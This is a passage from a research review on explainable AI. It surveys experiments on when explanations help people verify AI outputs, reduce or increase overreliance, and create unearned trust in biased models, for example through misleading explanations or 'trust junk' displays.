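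Kraft and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians the most and did not significantly help experienced ones. If that pattern holds, trainees could benefit more than an average over all clinicians suggests, and a test on trainees could overstate the benefit to specialists.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes shuffled explanations as a control, which most of these experiments lack. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with an explanation as well. In ten cases, the researchers had paired each feature in the explanation with another feature's contribution, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians gained as much from shuffled explanations as from real ones, the benefit could not come from the explanations' information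 about the model.

### What participants could have known

Many of these experiments count accepting a wrong output as a mistake. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object that a sensible decision can still turn out badly. Taking an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain is not a mistake, even if the day stays dry. They argue that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best choice.

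Meaningfully measuring error in people's decisions requires participants to know which outcomes are possible, which actions they can take, how each action will score in each outcome, and how the information on the screen relates to the outcomes. A perfectly rational person could then calculate the chance of each outcome and pick the action with the best expected score. The measure of error is how far a real participant falls short of that person's performance.

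Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI that is right 80% of the time predicts whether each flight will be late, and one group also sees LIME explanations. People lose 50 cents for booking a late flight or turning down a punctual one. The group with explanations follows more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the imagined researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance, even though nobody told the participants how often flights are late.

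In a simplified version of the task, suppose the AI correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts that a flight will be late. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80%, and the best choice is not to book. If only 10 flights in 100 are late, the AI flags 8 of those 10 but also 18 of the 90 punctual ones. The chance of a delay is then 8 in 26, or 31%, and the best choice is to book. A participant who sees the same screen in both situations cannot know whether to follow the AI.

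The objection also applies to the invented example at the start of this section. A user whose only useful knowledge was that the AI was right in 80% of cases should accept every output. She would be right 80 times in 100, more often than the user who saw no explanations, but her overreliance would be 100%.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions. Their standard applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one condition, and only 7 of those did so in every condition. Four others did not report enough detail to tell.

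Payment can cause a similar problem. Only 7 of the 39 studies judged decisions by the same rule they used to pay participants, and the two rules can favor different decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, for example, participants earned five cents for each correct review and an extra 50 cents if they got more than 90% right. Someone who accepted every output would have scored 84% and missed the extra payment, so participants might have had a financial reason to gamble on overruling the AI. However, they learned after each review whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to find out how reliable the AI was. Hullman and colleagues accept that such feedback can supply missing information, but note that one case teaches little and that people may need many.

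This objection does not invalidate the averages. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show whether a display changed people's accuracy, even if the participants lacked information. Haag's estimate of 0.09 measures this kind of change. But many of the experiments can't establish that people used the explanations badly. Participants might have started with a wrong idea of how common each outcome was, misread the display, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or chosen badly given what they believed. They might also have done as well as anyone could with the information they had.

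Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose separating these possibilities by measuring three values of an explanation for a stated decision. The first is the best performance anyone could achieve with it. The second is how much it could add to what people already achieve. The third is how much people's decisions actually improve when they see it.

Suppose an experiment finds that a bank's loan officers are right 78% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The bank cannot tell from this one-point gain alone whether the officers could do better with the same explanations. If an ideal user could reach 90% with them, the officers are missing useful information, and training or a clearer display might help. If an ideal user could reach only 79%, the officers already get everything they can from the explanations, and a better display of the same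 content would not help them.

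## When do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

An explanation can't help even an ideal user unless it contains information about whether the AI's output is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. This claim covers people who receive advice on individual cases and make the final decision themselves, but not developers who use explanations to debug a model.

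### Explanations that settle the answer

Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze and marks a path from the entrance to the exit. A person can trace the path and, if it never crosses a wall, confirm that the AI is right without searching the maze. Without the marked path, they could only trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take a very long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but a finished colouring can be checked by looking at each connection once.

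Suppose an AI labels a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted sentence doesn't show whether the label is right, so the reader has to read the whole review, as they would have without the AI. Highlighting is more useful when a single passage can confirm the answer. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, for example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough.

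Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tests of explanations to see when people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tests where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three tests, people also did as well as this when shown just the AI's answer and confidence. But Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The five successful tests also used mazes and question answering, so something else about these tasks could have contributed.

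Checking an explanation can often confirm an answer but not rule it out. If a marked path crosses a wall, that path is invalid, but another may exist. The explanation also has to fit the question. When a person must decide which of three exits has the shortest route, marking the route to one exit helps little, because they still have to measure the others. Fok and Weld expect that marking the shortest route to each exit would help. They also expect marking 90% of a path to help, since it leaves only a short stretch to find.

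An AI that is much less accurate than people can still help them if its explanations let them see when it is right, though they have to solve the remaining cases themselves. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI sorts pictures into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people see at once when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time on their own accepts the correct answers and solves the rest, so they end up right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). Someone who is right 50% of the time reaches 55%.

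For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. A marked path through a maze is useful if it reaches the exit, even if the AI found the exit in some other way. The weights of a large linear model are a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could confirm an answer by reading thousands of them.

### Which real tasks allow checking?

In most of the tasks used in explanation research, people cannot use an explanation to verify the model's answer. Whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay depends on events that have not happened yet. If two applicants have identical records and only one later defaults, the loan officer could not have worked out which one from any explanation of their scores. She can confirm that a missed payment in the explanation appears on the applicant's record, but this verifies only an input to the model,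 not its prediction.

A person might catch an error if the explanation exposes an obvious flaw, as when a lung-cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations that show what an AI relied on rarely improve decisions. An AI often makes mistakes for reasons that look sensible. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a person who rejects its answer may discard a correct one. Either way, that person has to start from scratch. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians could see which parts of an X-ray a biased model had used, but this did not significantly reduce the harm from its advice.

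Psychologists have found a similar divide in human groups. A group can recognise a member's correct answer if its members share a system such as arithmetic, have enough information, and know enough to follow a demonstration. The member with the correct answer must also have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Mathematical puzzles meet these conditions, but aesthetic judgements do not because they have no demonstrably correct answer.

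Trivia questions are closer to the puzzles, since players can compare an explanation with the clues in the question. In the tournaments reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and written explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Even always picking the right AI answer when there was one would have reached only 77.6%.

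Trivia teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues. This is a correlation, and the AIs may have cited clues more often on easier questions. Explanations seem to have played a small part overall. An experienced trivia player who coded recordings of the games found that teams relied on agreement between AIs in 54.8% of their decisions to revise an answer, and on an explanation in 4.4%.

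Gor and colleagues then examined 57 features of the explanations. The coherence of the reasoning was a good predictor of whether an AI was right, while players were more likely to trust explanations that contained quotations or were worded like the question. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both correctness and players' trust. A designer who adds quotations without checking that they support the answer could therefore make wrong answers more convincing. The gain from teamwork was also large partly because the writers had designed the questions so that people and AI would struggle with different ones.

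### The effort of checking

People may not check an explanation even when they could. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an AI's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half also saw a bar chart of how five features, including work experience and final grade, had affected the score.

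The charts for the wrong scores contained visible mistakes. One showed an applicant's final grade strongly lowering the score and their English also lowering it, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to notice such conflicts and move away from the score. With accurate scores, the charts made little difference. The charts also made people feel they understood the system better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). The "true" suitability came from only six graduate students' ratings, but an error in those ratings would not explain why the charts drew people towards the low scores.

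One possible reason is that comparing five bars with a CV takes almost as much effort as assessing the applicant from the CV. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice that depends on the effort involved. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks an error. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier and a right answer is worth the effort.

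Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five, and checking always leads to the right answer. If a right answer pays 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents on average (0.2 × 50), so people should check whenever they would do the work for less than that. If a right answer pays one cent, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent, which justifies almost no effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation was about as hard as doing the task. For example, reading an AI's written argument about a passage can take as much effort as answering the question from the passage. They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit. In most of the studies it was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot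 tests. Whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The first study varied the size of the maze and whether people saw the AI's path marked on it. The second replaced the marked path with written directions ("left, up, right…"), which people had to map onto the maze themselves. The third made the AI's mistakes more obvious, and the fourth varied the payment for a right answer. Positive numbers in this table mean that the change reduced overreliance:

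| Change | Maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked path added | 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Marked path added | 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Marked path added | 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Marked path in place of written directions | 25 × 25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Marked path in place of written directions | 50 × 50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
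| Path that stops at the wall, in place of no explanation | 50 × 50 | 3.34 | 1.31 to 5.36 |
| Bonus of 50 cents in place of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Marked path added, with bonuses | 50 × 50 | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

These are coefficients from a statistical model, so they do not translate directly into percentage points. Marked paths clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in the medium-sized mazes but did not find a clear one. Written directions contained the same information as the marked path but were no better than no explanation.

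One display in the third study turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. This result comes from 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. Software that can detect an illegal step has already found the error, so a real system could withhold the answer instead of relying on the user to notice the blue line.

The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between a fixed reward for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller reward for solving it with an explanation too. The smaller reward rose or fell after each choice until it approached the amount at which participants valued both options equally. In the medium-sized mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits out of 100, or slightly less than two cents, for a marked path than for written directions.

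Together the studies are good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance, because the researchers varied both directly. They are weaker evidence about products, because the maze explanations exposed every error, whereas a feature attribution may look the same whether the output is right or wrong. A hospital or bank can raise the stakes of a decision, but this won't help staff if the explanations give them nothing to check.

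### Learning from outcomes

An explanation that doesn't let people verify an answer might still become useful with experience. Suppose a loan officer learns how each loan turned out. After enough cases, she may notice that the model's scores are often wrong when its explanation puts most weight on recent job changes. She still can't verify any single score, but she can use the explanation to judge when to be careful.

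Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments give participants no chance to learn. They recoded all 74 studies from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice. Only ten studies included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants were told the correct answer after each case.

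Berger and colleagues then compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, it did better by an estimated 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the combination may have been no better. The estimated difference between these two conditions was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference when people had no explanations.

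None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. The ten that provided it may have differed from the others in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Only three of the ten reported how people's use of the AI changed from case to case, so the analysis can't show directly that people learned.

People who get both explanations and feedback could also do better without the explanations helping. Bansal and colleagues' participants received feedback after each beer review and did better with the AI's help than either people or the AI alone, but LIME's highlights did not add to this gain. Someone comparing studies only by whether they had explanations and feedback could still credit the gain to the combination. To find out whether feedback makes explanations more useful, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither.

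Gor and colleagues' tournaments offer some further evidence of learning. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later, after seeing over several rounds which systems did well. The tournaments had no comparison group without this information, and teams may have learned which AI to trust without learning anything from its explanations.

Many workplaces can't provide quick feedback. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Its staff could practise on past cases with known outcomes, but those cases would not include applicants the bank refused.

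### Telling people about a model's limitations

A designer might describe a model's weaknesses in advance if people can't learn them from outcomes. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the model was likely to be on that image, and a heatmap. Participants never learned which assessments were correct.

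Before the task, one group saw no examples, a second saw examples of confident assessments, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the result, even though the lesion was the same. In some analyses, this warning affected ratings of individual assessments, mainly compared with the group that saw no examples. It had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole once the researchers allowed for differences between participants. Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no measurable difference.

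Participants' judgements did not become better matched to the AI's performance over the 15 cases. Nobody told them which outputs were wrong, so this is to be expected if learning depends on feedback.

The researchers concluded that the set of cases people saw mattered more than the instructions they had read beforehand. Which of the five sets a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's performance, while the instructions added about 3%. But part of that 31% is arithmetic, because if everyone rated their trust at 70% regardless of the cases, the gap would still be larger for a set in which the AI did badly. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the instructions for another 5.4%. The study measured ratings, so it can't show whether a warning would lead people to reject more wrong assessments.

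### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also change the order or pace of a decision. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", a set of steps that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's advice. According to *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), users had to wait before seeing the AI's suggestion, ask for it if they wanted it, or commit to their own answer first. On the cost-benefit account, each step makes it less convenient to simply accept the AI's suggestion.

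The steps reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the steps also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right, and that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites later work with a similar trade-off, in which workflows that showed the AI's intermediate steps reduced blind acceptance but could lead people to reject correct advice.

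Spillner and colleagues found the opposite effect on overreliance. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI predicted each student's outcome and was right in 11 cases. Some participants saw the prediction immediately, and others had to give their own answer first. Half of each group also saw the three features that best matched the prediction.

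People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting its wrong predictions, whether or not they saw explanations. They also took longer to finish, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8 for the others. Their first answers were right 67% of the time, and final accuracy across all participants was 73%, the same as the AI's. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case became more open to the AI's suggestion.

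The conflict with the 2021 result may come from the tasks. In the student experiment, everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result could depend heavily on those four cases. The stakes were also imaginary. The researchers produced the explanations with a separate set of rules, so the explanations could not reveal systematic weaknesses in the AI. Still, the result shows that asking people to answer first does not reliably protect them from bad advice.

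The order of steps also changed how explanations affected trust. People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction reported more trust with explanations than without (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale). Those who saw the prediction immediately reported slightly less trust with explanations (3.09 against 3.25). A designer who tests an explanation in one workflow may therefore misjudge its effect in another.

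*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six additions to an AI that advised on meals for people with diabetes. The additions were written explanations, visual explanations, confidence levels, a request for the user to state their own confidence, questions from the AI that prompted reflection, and a chart comparing the AI's past performance with the user's. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions three times: alone, with the AI's suggestion, and with the suggestion plus one of the six additions.

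In 203 cases, participants answered correctly on their own and then saw a wrong suggestion from the AI. They abandoned the right answer in 94 of those cases. Showing the AI's confidence level significantly improved accuracy. Asking people to state their own confidence did not, and they rated that version harder to use and less trustworthy than the one with written explanations. Chen and colleagues think the extra mental effort may have offset the benefit of reflection.

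These comparisons are weak evidence because only 18 users saw each addition. Everyone also saw the additions on their third attempt at a question, so some of the improvement could come from having another chance to think. The paper's text doesn't match its tables on which of the other additions improved accuracy or lowered trust, so the paper is not a sound basis for ranking all six.

Changing the AI's advice itself can improve appropriate reliance without helping people catch the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, giving people separate advice for each type of input, along with explanations, raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, but made no measurable difference when the AI was wrong.

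### Differences between people

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and they measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Vasconcelos and colleagues expected this trait to change the effect of explanations in their largest mazes but found no evidence that it did. An exploratory analysis of the middle-sized mazes suggested that explanations made less difference to people who scored high on the trait, perhaps because they checked the AI's answer anyway.

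Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, studied the same trait, need for cognition, in loan decisions. They gave 288 people eight applications each, with no AI, an AI without explanations, or an AI with one of four types of explanation. People with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or how mentally demanding they found the task. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

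The type of explanation may have mattered more than the trait, although the evidence is tentative. In their planned tests, Cau and Spano found no significant differences in accuracy between the types of AI assistance. In a later exploratory analysis, counterfactual explanations were associated with higher accuracy, but this advantage almost disappeared when the AI was right. This is consistent with counterfactuals helping people reject wrong outputs without making them doubt right ones. However, each condition had only 48 people, and the AI was wrong in only three of the eight applications. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions, so a designer who relied on clarity ratings might discard counterfactuals too early.

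If being able to verify an answer matters, knowledge of the task should matter too, since people need to know what a correct answer looks like. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which non-experts were more likely to over-rely on AI because they were less able to judge whether an output was right. But the newer experiments do not show a simple pattern. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but followed it about as often as others did. In Hunsicker and colleagues' study, 40% of participants had experience as recruiters, and controlling for that experience did not change the main results.

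Someone can also be good at a task without being good at using advice about it. In the trivia tournaments, the teams best at deciding when to follow an AI were those with middling scores when answering on their own. Some strong teams rejected correct suggestions, and some weak teams accepted wrong ones. Nine teams are too few to establish a general rule, but the result gives an employer reason to test how well its experts use an AI's advice before assuming that their expertise will protect them from the AI's errors.

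## How do explanations create trust that a model has not earned?

If a bank's model gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes, an explanation that omits the postcode is false, and a loan officer who believes it may trust a biased model. But true explanations can also mislead her. One may accurately compare the applicant's income with other people's, which is irrelevant because it doesn't show how the model used income. Another may correctly state by how much the postcode lowered the score, and she may conclude from the precise figure that the model is competent. In each case she trusts the model more, although it has not improved.

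### False explanations

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) ran an early test of false explanations with law students. They asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether that person would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored past jail terms and missed court dates.

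Of these students, 41 saw either the model's own rules or one of three lists of rules that supposedly explained it. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What participants saw | Race and gender included? | Jail terms and missed court dates included? | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
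| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each row represents only about ten people (9.1% is one person in 11), so the difference between 70% and 88% means little. The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is much harder to attribute to chance.

All three explanations matched the model's predictions in more than 97% of cases, so close agreement with a model's outputs does not show that an explanation lists the right features. The students sensibly looked for features that have no place in a bail decision, but the lists they checked were false. Another six students could explore various explanations of the model interactively, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to establish a remedy, but the result suggests that interactive exploration protects against unearned trust better than reading a single explanation.

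False explanations do not always persuade people. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers. Participants who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), none of the explanations made people trust a classifier that was right only 3% of the time. Participants in both studies could compare the AI's outputs with their own judgement. Lakkaraju and Bastani's students saw no individual predictions, so they could judge the model only by its explanation.

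### Accurate information that has nothing to do with the fault

Developers can deliberately make explanation tools hide what a biased model relies on, but people can also come to trust such a model when everything on the screen is true. *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* (Wall, Matzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "trust junk" for a display that raises trust without any meaningful connection to the model or its data. The paper collects nine common claims about what makes people trust AI systems, such as reporting high accuracy, showing where a model came from and offering more views of the data. It compares each design choice to a knob that can help people judge a system when turned up moderately but can overwhelm or mislead them when turned up too far, even if the designer meant well.

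Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a model meant to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It used no other information, although grades and class rank were available.

The model was still 93.7% accurate on data about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, because nearly all of them had passed. That accuracy looks impressive only to someone who doesn't know that predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate. For every 1,000 candidates, the simpler rule would have made 52 errors, while the discriminatory model made 63. The model made 11 more errors because it wrongly failed more Black men than it correctly failed.

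The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group (28 people) saw a candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. The second (27 people) also saw accuracy statistics for the model. The third (28 people) saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others on each feature, and short profiles of three similar candidates. Each participant judged whether each of eight candidates would pass.

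The displays contained no false statements, but they omitted anything that would have exposed the model, such as how much each feature mattered. Because the displays charted every feature, the model appeared to use them all. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

| Measure | Group shown everything | Comparison |
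|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% in the other two groups |
| Trust score | 25.3 | 16.8 in the group shown least |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 in the other two groups |
| Rated fairness across races (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 3.9 in the group shown least |

In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody in any group fully identified what the model used, and only three people came close. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics.

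The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had so few participants. The gap in agreement was about one extra decision out of eight, and a rough calculation from the published statistics puts the true gap between about 6 and 20 percentage points. All participants judged the same invented model, so the result might differ with another model or another set of candidates. The experiment also introduced the charts and the similar candidates at the same time, so it can't show which of them persuaded people.

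Some of the extra agreement may have been reasonable. Real results for similar candidates are evidence about whether someone will pass, so a participant who used them might have agreed with the model without trusting it. This can't explain the higher trust scores, because nothing in the added information was a reason to think better of the model. Correll and colleagues also report that people in the fullest condition made a larger share of their errors by following the model (89.3% against 75.3%). But this is expected of anyone who follows a model more often, so it adds little to the finding on agreement.

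### Explanations with no content

An explanation can raise trust even if it contains almost no information. The idea comes from an experiment that Langer and colleagues published in 1978, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copier. Langer and colleagues thought that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to, such as a larger request.

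In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether explanations that look like reasons but are empty could increase trust in a simulated nutrition app. One of these "placebic" explanations was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Thirty people, ten in each group, used the app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight. Two of the ten who received no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who received placebic explanations and all ten who received real ones.

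The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. One of the "empty" explanations included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, so some people may have chosen the salad for that reason, which makes this finding less clear. Eiband and colleagues only described their results and did not test them statistically because the groups were so small.

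*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment that compared how much people liked explanations with how much they learned from them. In it, 189 Americans practised choosing the age at which people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice case, everyone saw the best age. One group saw nothing more, another also saw an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", and the last also saw a useful one, for example that people with long lifespans should claim later because waiting raises their monthly payments.

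In a later test without help, people who had seen no explanations were off by an average of 2.87 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.52 for those who had seen useful ones. The useful-explanation group did significantly better than the empty-explanation group, yet the two were equally satisfied with the AI. People were no more satisfied with their practice when they got empty explanations than when they got none, so adding an explanation doesn't always please people. But, as with Bansal and colleagues' displays, a satisfaction survey would not have shown which kind was more useful.

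An empty explanation also has to look sensible to create trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not from a machine. Eiband and colleagues suggest that experiments should include a group with empty explanations, which would serve the same purpose as the shuffled explanations in the insulin study.

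### Taking a true explanation for more than it is

People can understand an accurate explanation and still draw a false conclusion from it. For example, an applicant who reads the counterfactual explanation that lower debts would have led to approval may infer that debt was the most important factor. But the explanation describes one change that would have been enough, and other factors may have influenced the score more.

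Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for this kind of mistake with 200 people and four types of explanation. They used simple models that a person can read directly, so they knew the explanations were faithful. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and one about something it left open.

Participants understood charts of feature importance and pictures of the boundary between a model's outputs more easily than counterfactual explanations and descriptions of the model's structure, but they also over-interpreted these charts and pictures most often. Those who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised that it left the question open. A designer who tests only whether people understand a chart could therefore choose one that leaves many of them confident in a wrong conclusion.

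People can also treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, just as they might with a colleague who gives reasons. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined how this might lead to worse decisions. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then made a final choice. About half also saw SHAP attributions. The researchers had altered some of the cars' data so that the AI was wrong half the time, and participants never learned which answers were right.

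On average, participants corrected 0.6 errors by following the AI and abandoned 1.0 right answers, so the advice made their decisions slightly worse. A survey after the task asked how transparent and competent they thought the AI was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimates the strength of each link in a chain, holding the other measures constant. These are the links from perceived transparency to abandoning right answers:

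| Path | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

As designers hope, the direct effect of finding the AI more transparent was that people were less likely to accept its wrong answers. But people who saw it as more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with accepting more wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues suggest that people who hold the AI responsible feel less need to justify a decision, so they put less effort into checking it. The combined effect of perceived competence and responsibility outweighed the direct benefit. The total effect on correcting errors was almost the same size (0.174), which suggests that people who saw the AI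 as transparent followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

This chain from explanations to beliefs to abandoned answers is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of people with and without explanations. The published correlations imply that those with explanations abandoned only about 0.3 more right answers out of 12, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the beliefs. Participants reported their beliefs after the task, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had already followed it.

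Other studies disagree on whether people take an explanation as a sign of competence. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people rated a system as more reliable and competent when it came with an explanation, and overall trust rose whether the explanation took the form of rules, pictures or ordinary language. But Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found no reliable effect when they added a short panel headed "Why this analysis" to an AI assistant on a Reddit page. Their 270 participants did not rate the assistant as significantly more intelligent with the panel than without it. The participants saw it only briefly beside a post, so they may have paid the panel little attention. (Explanations that language models write can also persuade people to accept wrong answers, as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*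 (2026) found among people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem themselves.)

### When better understanding lowers trust

An explanation can also reduce trust that a model doesn't deserve. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six displays from five visualization tools, including LIME and SHAP. In the main comparison, 438 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, looked at seven decisions by a loan model that was biased against women. In one test, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants answered questions about the model's decisions and which features had mattered, then rated its fairness and their trust in it.

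People who understood the model better trusted it less, though the correlation was modest (−0.28, or about 8% of the variation in trust). Perceived bias explained nearly all of this relationship. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, so an extra point of comprehension went with about 0.63 fewer points of trust through perceived bias. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust. These participants trusted the model less because they could see what was wrong with it, not because understanding makes people suspicious of models in general.

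The researchers then ran three experiments to test cause and effect. In this table, the effects are in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit figures for each feature's effect | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
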